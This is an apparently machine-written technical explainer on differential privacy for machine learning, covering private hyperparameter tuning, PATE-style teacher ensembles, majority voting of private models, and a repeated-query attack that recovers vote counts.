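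An engineer who knows in advance what score is good enough can do better by training until a model reaches it and publishing that model. The probability of publishing y is then p divided by the probability that a run reaches the threshold. Changing one person's data changes each of these two probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so the guarantee is 2ε. But if the threshold is too high, the search may never end, and if it is too low, the model may be mediocre. Lowering the threshold during the search does not solve this, because Liu and Talwar show that trying R thresholds this way can multiply the privacy loss by R.

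### From 3ε to 2ε

Papernot and Steinke get a 2ε guarantee without a threshold by changing the distribution of the number of runs T. Their family of distributions has a shape parameter η > −1, and for δ = 0 the guarantee is (2 + η)ε. Liu and Talwar's rule is the case η = 1. Setting η = 0 gives the logarithmic distribution, where T = j with probability (1 − γ)^j/(j·ln(1/γ)). The probability of publishing an unlikely output y is then roughly proportional to p/(γ + (1 − γ)p₀), which has only two factors that can change.

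A negative η gives a privacy bound below 2ε, but η = −0.5 did very poorly in Papernot and Steinke's comparison because the search often stops after very few runs. The logarithmic distribution has the same problem to a lesser degree. With an average of ten runs, the search stops after a single run 27% of the time.

Liu and Talwar's theorem for random stopping is too weak to use when the candidates have a positive δ. If the hospital's candidates are (1, 10⁻⁶)-private and γ = 0.1, the theorem gives a total δ of about 0.16. Papernot and Steinke prove that the total δ is at most the candidates' δ times the average number of runs. If the number of runs follows the logarithmic distribution with a mean of ten, the officer can report (2, 10⁻⁵). Composition over exactly ten runs gave her an ε of almost 10 from the same (ε, δ) pairs.

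### The Rényi bounds

For DP-SGD, RDP gives a better result. If one run has RDP value r(α) at order α, the best of T runs under the logarithmic distribution has at most

r(α) + (1 − 1/α̂)·r(α̂) + ln(1/γ)/α̂ + ln(E[T])/(α − 1),

where the analyst may choose any second order α̂ ≥ 1. The average number of runs, E[T], enters only through a logarithm. For the hospital's Gaussian example, where one model has ε ≈ 0.87 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives:

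| Number of runs | ε for the best model (random number with this average) | ε for all models (exactly this number) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 59 |

Papernot and Steinke also analyse the Poisson distribution, under which the number of runs is usually close to its average μ. Its bound is r(α) + μδ̂ + ln(μ)/(α − 1), provided that one run is also (ε̂, δ̂)-private with e^ε̂ ≤ 1 + 1/(α − 1). The Poisson distribution suits short searches. In the hospital's example with three runs on average, it gives ε ≈ 1.4, compared with 1.65 for the logarithmic distribution, but 5% of searches train no model. At ten runs, the logarithmic distribution has the slightly smaller ε. In their experiment, which tuned the learning rate of an MNIST network and repeated the search 500 times, the Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given ε.

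All these bounds require engineers to draw the settings independently of earlier results, and the same privacy guarantee must hold for every setting. When a hyperparameter affects privacy, as the number of training steps does, engineers can adjust the noise so that every candidate meets the same target, and use the largest RDP value among the candidates at each order.

Ordinary composition has neither restriction. *The Role of Adaptive Optimizers for Honest Private Hyperparameter Selection* (2021) found that, with RDP-style accounting, ordinary composition can cover a significant number of candidates within the minimum overhead of Liu and Talwar's method. In the hospital's example, releasing exactly three models has ε ≈ 1.6, so the engineers could adapt each run to the last and publish all three with about the same privacy loss as a short random search. For longer adaptive searches, the method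 in *Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning using Local Bayesian Optimization* (Sopa, 2025) protects the search steps themselves. It fits a statistical model to noisy validation scores and uses it to estimate privately which direction to move the hyperparameters to improve those scores. It substantially outperformed even non-private random search when there were many hyperparameters.

### How much better a method could be

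In general, 2ε is the best possible privacy guarantee. Liu and Talwar consider K candidates whose chances of success are all about 1/√K. Changing roughly ln(√K)/ε records can raise any one candidate's chance to nearly 1. Before the change, a selection method must pick some candidate with probability 1/K or less. To pick that candidate reliably after the change, the method must increase this probability by a factor of about K. Because K is the square of √K and the number of changed records is the same, this requires about 2ε per record.

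The lower bound concerns the worst case, and DP-SGD may leak less. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) tested this with privacy audits, which attack a training procedure to measure how much it leaks. The general bound for private selection is tight, but the audits found much less leakage from hyperparameter tuning than the bound allows, and the paper proves smaller bounds for that case.

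Computing time is another constraint. Suppose half of all runs reach a target score, and the hospital wants to miss it at most once in a million searches. Without privacy, the best of 20 runs is enough. Random stopping needs on the order of a million runs, because it must almost never stop early. Talwar, in *Privacy-Computation Trade-Offs in Private Repetition and Metaselection*, combines the two approaches by repeating the whole random search a fixed number of times:

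| Method | Privacy loss | Approximate number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best of a fixed number | 20ε | 20 |
| Three random searches | 9ε | 300 |
| Two random searches | 6ε | 2,000 |
| One random search | 3ε | 1,000,000 |

Talwar proves that no general method can do much better. If the privacy loss stays within a constant multiple of ε, the number of runs must grow as a power of one over the failure probability. Most searches can accept a higher failure rate. Israel's Ministry of Health used random stopping when it released data on 2014 births.

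The newest improvement, from *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2025), lets candidates have different privacy guarantees. If candidate i is ε_i-private and is selected, the privacy loss is about 2ε_i. Selecting a model with ε = 0.5 over one with ε = 4 therefore gives a loss of about 1, even though the search also trained the less private model. This lets the hospital look for the most private model that is accurate enough. But its officer can't promise a loss of 1 before the search, because the other model might be selected. A guarantee fixed in advance must use the largest ε_i, which gives about 8.

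### Tuning on a small random sample

The engineers can also tune on a small random sample of the patients. In *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023), each record enters the tuning sample independently with probability q = 0.1. A random search on this sample picks the settings, and one more run trains the final model, either on all the records or only on those outside the sample.

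Suppose each run has ε = 1 and δ = 0, and the search uses the logarithmic distribution. Tuning on all the data has ε = 2. Tuning on a secret tenth of the data reduces this, through amplification, to ln(1 + 0.1(e² − 1)) ≈ 0.49. A final run on all the records adds 1, for a total of 1.49.

If the final run leaves out the tuning sample, each patient contributes to only one of the two stages. Her record has a 10% chance of entering the search, where it can change probabilities by a factor of up to e², and a 90% chance of entering the final run, where the factor is at most e. The weighted average of these factors gives ε = ln(0.1e² + 0.9e) ≈ 1.16. Koskela and Kulkarni prove an RDP version of this bound. Their bound is not always tight, since for long searches on very small samples it exceeded the bound for the design that reuses the sample.

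The method also saves computing time. Fifteen runs on a tenth of the data plus one run on all of it take as much computation as 2.5 full runs, a sixth of what 15 full runs would take. With 45 runs, the saving is about eightfold. Koskela and Kulkarni drew the number of runs from a Poisson distribution with these averages and tested the method on images of everyday objects, images of clothing, MNIST and film reviews. Both designs gave better accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's search on the full data for the same total ε.

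The final run needs settings that suit a larger dataset. Koskela and Kulkarni keep the clipping length, noise level, sampling rate and number of steps, and multiply the learning rate by the ratio of the dataset sizes. If the dataset is ten times as large, the batches are too, so the averaged noise is a tenth as large. Multiplying the learning rate by ten restores the same total noise in the weights. With the Adam optimizer, which adapts its step sizes during training, leaving the learning rate unchanged worked better.

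Reusing the settings also assumes that they caused the winner's high score. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) points out that selecting the best model does not identify the best hyperparameters. Mediocre settings can win through one lucky run, and the final run with those settings will then probably score lower.

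## Publishing only the vote of the models

The hospital can also keep its models on its own servers, let clinics send in cases, and return only the label that most models vote for. Cynthia Dwork and Vitaly Feldman formalized this setting in 2018 as private prediction. The hospital can then train the models without noise, as long as each model trains on a separate group of patients. Removing one patient's record affects the training of only one model, so it changes at most one vote, even if that model changes completely.

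The exact majority vote is still not private. If six of eleven models predict that a patient will be readmitted and five predict that she won't, one changed vote reverses the answer, so the hospital has to add noise to the vote counts.

### Teachers, noisy votes and a student

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith introduced the general method, subsample-and-aggregate, in 2007. It runs any computation on disjoint parts of the data and combines the results privately, which avoids having to analyse how a single record affects the computation. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) turned it into PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which we compared with bagging earlier. Its N teachers train without noise. For each of B public inputs, PATE counts the teachers' votes, adds Laplace noise of scale b to every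 class's count, and labels the input with the class that has the highest noisy count. A student model trains on these labels, and the hospital publishes only the student.

One changed vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Each of these two changes adds at most 1/b to the privacy loss, so one answer has ε₀ = 2/b. Papernot and colleagues used b = 20, for which their theorem gives ε₀ = 0.1, although they also quote 0.05.

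The number of teachers does not appear in ε₀, but every answer draws on the same private records, so the answers compose. For B answers, the total ε is Bε₀ with δ = 0, or ½Bε₀² + ε₀√(2B ln(1/δ)) by advanced composition. With the older version of advanced composition, Papernot and colleagues get ε ≈ 5.8 for 100 answers at δ = 10⁻⁵ and about 26 for 1,000 answers at δ = 10⁻⁶. A hospital that answered clinics directly would have to stop at some point, but the student can answer any number of questions. It has seen only public inputs and noisy labels, so by post-processing neither answering more questions nor publishing the student's weights adds to the privacy loss.

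*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* replaces Laplace noise with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The RDP value of one answer at order α is then α/σ², and B answers have Bα/σ². Converting at the best order gives

ε = B/σ² + 2√(B ln(1/δ))/σ.

More teachers improve privacy indirectly, because the hospital can add more noise to a larger vote and still usually get the right winner. Suppose all the teachers agree on a yes-or-no question, and the hospital wants the noisy winner to be right 99% of the time. With ten teachers, σ can be about 3, so at δ = 10⁻⁵ a single answer has ε ≈ 2.3 and a hundred answers together have ε ≈ 33. With 100 teachers, σ can be 30, and a hundred answers together have ε ≈ 2.3. But each teacher then learns from only 100 patients.

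MNIST has enough images for a large ensemble, and Papernot and colleagues trained 250 teachers on it. The teachers averaged 83.9% accuracy, but their noisy vote was right 93.2% of the time. The student reached 98% accuracy from 100 labels because it also learned from unlabelled images.

### Lower cost when the teachers agree

The formulas above hold for any votes, including a near tie. If nearly all teachers agree, the noise almost never changes the winner, whether or not one record is missing. Papernot and colleagues bound the privacy loss using the probability q that the noisy winner differs from the true one. Suppose 205 of 250 teachers choose one digit and five choose each of the other nine. With b = 20, q is at most 0.0012, and the RDP value of the answer at order 9 falls from 0.045 to about 0.0003.

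*Scalable Private Learning with PATE* also withholds the answer when the teachers disagree. It adds noise to the highest vote count and compares the result with a threshold, typically 60–80% of the number of teachers. This check uses the private votes, so every question uses some of the privacy budget, including those that get no answer, and so the check adds much more noise than the answers do. Withholding answers reduces accuracy only slightly, because labels the teachers disagree on are often wrong.

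| Task | Method | Answers | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original PATE | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | With refusals | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | Original PATE | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| House numbers | With refusals | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| 150 printed symbols | Original PATE | 4,000 | 4.3 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
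| 150 printed symbols | With refusals | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

The symbols task used 5,000 teachers and about 65 million images. Advanced composition, which ignores how the teachers voted, would give ε = 8.42 for the task's last row instead of 2.03.

These smaller values of ε depend on the private votes, so publishing them also leaks a little private information. An officer who reports one has to add noise to it first, which raises the estimate by less than 50%, according to *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning*, by Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, also uses agreement among models trained on disjoint data to answer long sequences of questions.

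### Private votes or private training

A single privately trained model can answer any number of questions, so voting is worthwhile only if it is more accurate. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) compared the two approaches using linear models on MNIST. The voting ensemble had 256 models and drew each answer at random, choosing a class with v votes with probability proportional to e^(βv). At ε = 1 and δ = 0, voting was the most accurate private prediction method for small numbers of questions, but a privately trained model became more accurate at about 80 questions. At δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD was at least as accurate as voting for any number of questions.

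The comparison at δ = 0 was too kind to voting. Van der Maaten and Hannun set β = ε/B for B answers, as if one record could change an answer's probability by a factor of at most e^β. But a changed vote takes support from one class and gives it to another. If all the models agree, this can raise the probability of another class by a factor close to e^(2β). A guarantee that holds for every possible vote needs β = ε/(2B), and the crossover then comes at between 40 and 50 questions. For δ > 0 they also give

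β = √(2/B)·(√(ln(1/δ) + ε) − √ln(1/δ)),

which remains valid. The privacy loss of one answer can be close to 2β, but its possible values always lie within an interval of width 2β, half the width that a general guarantee of 2β would allow.

### When several teachers share a record

If r teachers train on the same patient's record, removing that record can change r votes, so the noise in each count must be r times as large for the same ε. If all N teachers train on all the patients' records, one record could in principle reverse a unanimous vote, and noise large enough to hide that change would also obscure the result.

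In *Differentially Private Bagging*, Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar (2019) nevertheless find a use for overlap. They split the data into disjoint parts and train a teacher on each part. They do this for r different splits, so each record reaches exactly r teachers. The example command in their code uses 50 splits into 100 parts, or 5,000 teachers. Compared with a single split, there are 50 times as many votes and 50 times as much noise, so the noise is no larger relative to the number of votes. The vote becomes more reliable because it depends less on which records land in the same part.

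A NeurIPS (2019) review of the paper puts the privacy loss of one answer at λ when the Laplace noise has scale r/λ. The privacy loss is 2λ if we count both the class that loses votes and the class that gains them, as PATE does.

The paper also introduces tighter accounting. Suppose 50 teachers have seen a patient's record, and on some question 30 vote "high risk" and 20 vote "low risk". Without her record, at most 30 votes could move from "high" to "low", or 20 the other way, so the worst case of 50 votes moving in the same direction cannot occur. If all 50 agree, there is no improvement. This is the opposite of PATE's analysis, where agreement lowers the privacy loss. The accounting also keeps separate totals for each patient, and for adding and removing a record. It takes the largest total only after the last answer, because the patient most exposed by one answer may not be the most exposed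 by the next.

The method was more accurate than ordinary subsample-and-aggregate on a private heart failure dataset and on public census data, but the gains were small. In one test with gradient-boosted trees at ε = 1, repeated splitting raised accuracy from 57.6% to 57.9%, and the tighter accounting raised it to 59.1%. At ε = 5 the three figures were 61.1%, 61.9% and 62.4%. Each figure is for the best number of parts and splits at that ε. One reviewer objected that the paper compared its method with a framework from 2007 rather than with PATE. The authors replied that PATE's data-dependent bound had almost never helped in their experiments.

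Another way to handle overlap is to count records instead of votes. Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, count the fewest records one must remove, along with every model that used any of them, so that all the remaining models answer "no". Adding or removing one patient changes this count by at most 1, however many models used her record.

In a simple version of their method, the hospital cuts its data into 20 parts of 500 patients and trains a model on each of the 190 possible pairs of parts. Each model therefore trains on 1,000 patients, as it would with ten disjoint parts. The hospital then counts how many parts it must remove to eliminate every model that predicts "yes". This count is 0 if all the models predict "no" and 19 if they all predict "yes", and one patient changes it by at most 1. The same noise is therefore about half as large relative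 to the range as it would be in a vote of ten models. Counting the 190 votes directly would gain nothing from the overlap, because one patient could change 19 of them, the same share as one vote in ten.

This method requires 190 training runs instead of ten. It also requires finding the smallest set of parts, an NP-complete problem that could be very slow for large ensembles. The models also have to be individually reliable, because Steinke and Steinke guarantee the right answer when all the models agree, but not when the vote is mixed.

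### A majority of models that are already private

Now suppose every model trains on all 10,000 patients with its own guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0, and the hospital uses nine of them to avoid ties. Composition gives ε = 9 for their majority vote on one yes-or-no question. *Optimized Tradeoffs for Private Prediction with Majority Ensembling* (Jiang, Zhang and Joshi, 2024) explains why this is pessimistic. The clinic sees only the majority, but composition covers an attacker who sees all nine votes and allows for the worst possible way of combining them.

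Suppose each of three models votes "high risk" with probability 1% without a certain patient's record and 2.7% with it, a factor of e. The probability that all three vote "high risk" then rises by a factor of e³. But a majority needs only two such votes, and its probability rises from 0.030% to 0.22%, a factor of about e². For nine models the corresponding factor is e⁵, so their majority without added noise has ε = 5.

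If the target is smaller, some randomness is necessary. For a target of mε, the simplest method is to pick m of the N models at random and publish their majority vote. Composition guarantees that this meets the target. Jiang and colleagues show that this method is a special case of a more general scheme, which takes all N votes, publishes the true majority with a probability that depends on the margin, and otherwise publishes the result of a coin toss. With 11 models and m = 3, the majority of three random models matches the true majority 58% of the time when the vote is 6–5 and 95% when it is 9–2. If the probability of using the true majority were instead fixed at roughly m/N, the published result would be right only about 64% of the time, even for a unanimous vote.

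Their main theorem allows the hospital to pick 2m − 1 models instead of m for the same total privacy loss of mε. With m = 3, it can ask five of the 11 models, and if all 11 would split 9–2, the majority of those five always matches the majority of all 11. If m is at least (N + 1)/2, the hospital can publish the exact majority of all N models. The theorem gives no gain for m = 1, and they prove that no method then has a smaller worst-case error than picking one model at random.

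The theorem requires δ = 0 and models that vote independently with identical probabilities, such as repeated runs of the same algorithm on the same data. The requirement of identical probabilities is unnecessary. If every model's probability of voting "yes" rises by a small percentage, the probability of a "yes" majority rises by at most that percentage times the average number of decisive "yes" votes in such a majority. A "yes" vote is decisive only when exactly (N + 1)/2 models vote "yes", so this average cannot exceed (N + 1)/2. Adding up small changes gives a total privacy loss of at most (N + 1)ε/2 for the exact majority, and the same argument covers "no". For any 2m − 1 of the models the bound is therefore mε, and choosing them at random does not raise it.

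For δ > 0, Jiang and colleagues use linear programming to calculate the best probability for each margin. There are infinitely many privacy conditions, one for each combination of the models' possible vote probabilities, but the worst cases are always in a limited set of extreme combinations. A laptop can solve the problem for up to 41 models, or more than 100 if δ = 0.

They tested the result with 11 teachers on two classes each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Random guessing would therefore be right half the time. They compared private teachers with the Gaussian version of PATE at the same guarantee per answer, about (0.27, 0.0003) for MNIST and (0.26, 0.0003) for Fashion-MNIST. Averages over 100 questions:

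| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| PATE with Gaussian noise | 64% | 64% |
| Private teachers, random three vote | 76% | 93% |
| Private teachers, optimized for the margin | 80% | 96% |

PATE did badly because 11 votes are too few. This guarantee requires noise with a standard deviation of about 21, so even a unanimous vote would produce the right label only 64% of the time. PATE's data-dependent bound does not help, because an ensemble this small does not meet its conditions even when all the teachers agree.

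The experiment does not show that the optimized noise was necessary, though. Each MNIST teacher had a guarantee of (0.0892, 10⁻⁴). By simple addition, publishing all 11 teachers would have ε = 0.98, and their exact majority vote could then answer any number of questions without increasing ε. Jiang and colleagues instead add up the privacy loss of each answer and report a total ε of 5.35 for 20 questions and 15.0 for 100. Four answers are enough to exceed 0.98. The teachers also trained on "equally divided subsets" of the data. If those subsets were disjoint, then by parallel composition all 11 teachers together have the same guarantee as one, and the hospital would not need to add noise to the vote.

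The same limit applies to the hospital's nine models. One answer has ε = 5 instead of 9, but the ε values of two answers add up to 10. From the second question onwards, the officer should therefore use the joint guarantee of ε = 9, which covers every future question. Publishing only the vote of private models reduces ε most when the hospital needs very few answers.

An ensemble is not always a good use of a fixed privacy budget. *Private Synthetic Data Meets Ensemble Learning* (Sun, Azizan and colleagues, 2023) divided a total of ε = 3 among three private synthetic datasets made from the same records, trained a classifier on each and combined the classifiers. For methods that generate data from noisy summary statistics, this was no better than using the whole budget on one synthetic dataset. The ensemble did help with generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic records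 by training against a second network that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The best results came from giving each run a random 20% of the records. Random sampling amplifies privacy, so each run could use ε = 2.26 instead of 1 within the same total.

### Voting on the next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an ensemble of language models has to combine its models' predictions for every token. SubMix, an early system of this kind, fine-tunes several models on disjoint parts of a private corpus and mixes their predictions with those of a public model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that the private models get more weight where they agree.

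According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, PATE-style text generation needs more than 30 fine-tuned models in memory at once. Newer methods avoid training by putting disjoint groups of private examples into separate prompts for a single pretrained model. Each prompt serves as a teacher, and a record still affects only one of the predictions.

When the models generate text, privacy loss is counted per token instead of per answer. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this uses up the privacy budget quickly and has limited earlier methods to small amounts of text. If every token has ε₀ = 0.1, a synthetic discharge summary of 500 tokens has ε ≈ 14 at δ = 10⁻⁶ by advanced composition, and a second one from the same patients brings the total to about 22.

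*InvisibleInk* (2025) avoids the second increase by using a separate batch of private records for each text. By parallel composition, a thousand summaries then have the same guarantee as one, and the privacy loss grows only with the maximum length of a text. The number of records limits how many texts can be generated this way.

### What repeated questions reveal

The noise protects each training record, but it does not keep the vote counts secret. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (2022) describes an attack that sends PATE the same question many times. The teachers' votes stay the same while the noise changes, so the frequency of each answer shows how far apart the counts are.

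Suppose 100 teachers split 60–40 and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 40. The leading class then wins about 64% of the time. By repeating the query 1,000 times, an attacker can estimate the 20-vote lead with a standard error of about two votes. The Gaussian formula gives ε ≈ 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for those 1,000 answers. On standard PATE benchmarks, the attack accurately reconstructed the counts while staying well within PATE's privacy budget and asking no more questions than ordinary users do.

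Learning the vote counts by repeating a question does not violate differential privacy, because the counts would be almost the same without any one patient. The counts can still reveal something the hospital meant to hide, such as how divided its models are about a particular case. Storing the first answer and returning it every time would stop exact repetition, but an attacker could get around this by making tiny changes to the input. If the hospital publishes only a student model, outsiders cannot query the teachers at all.
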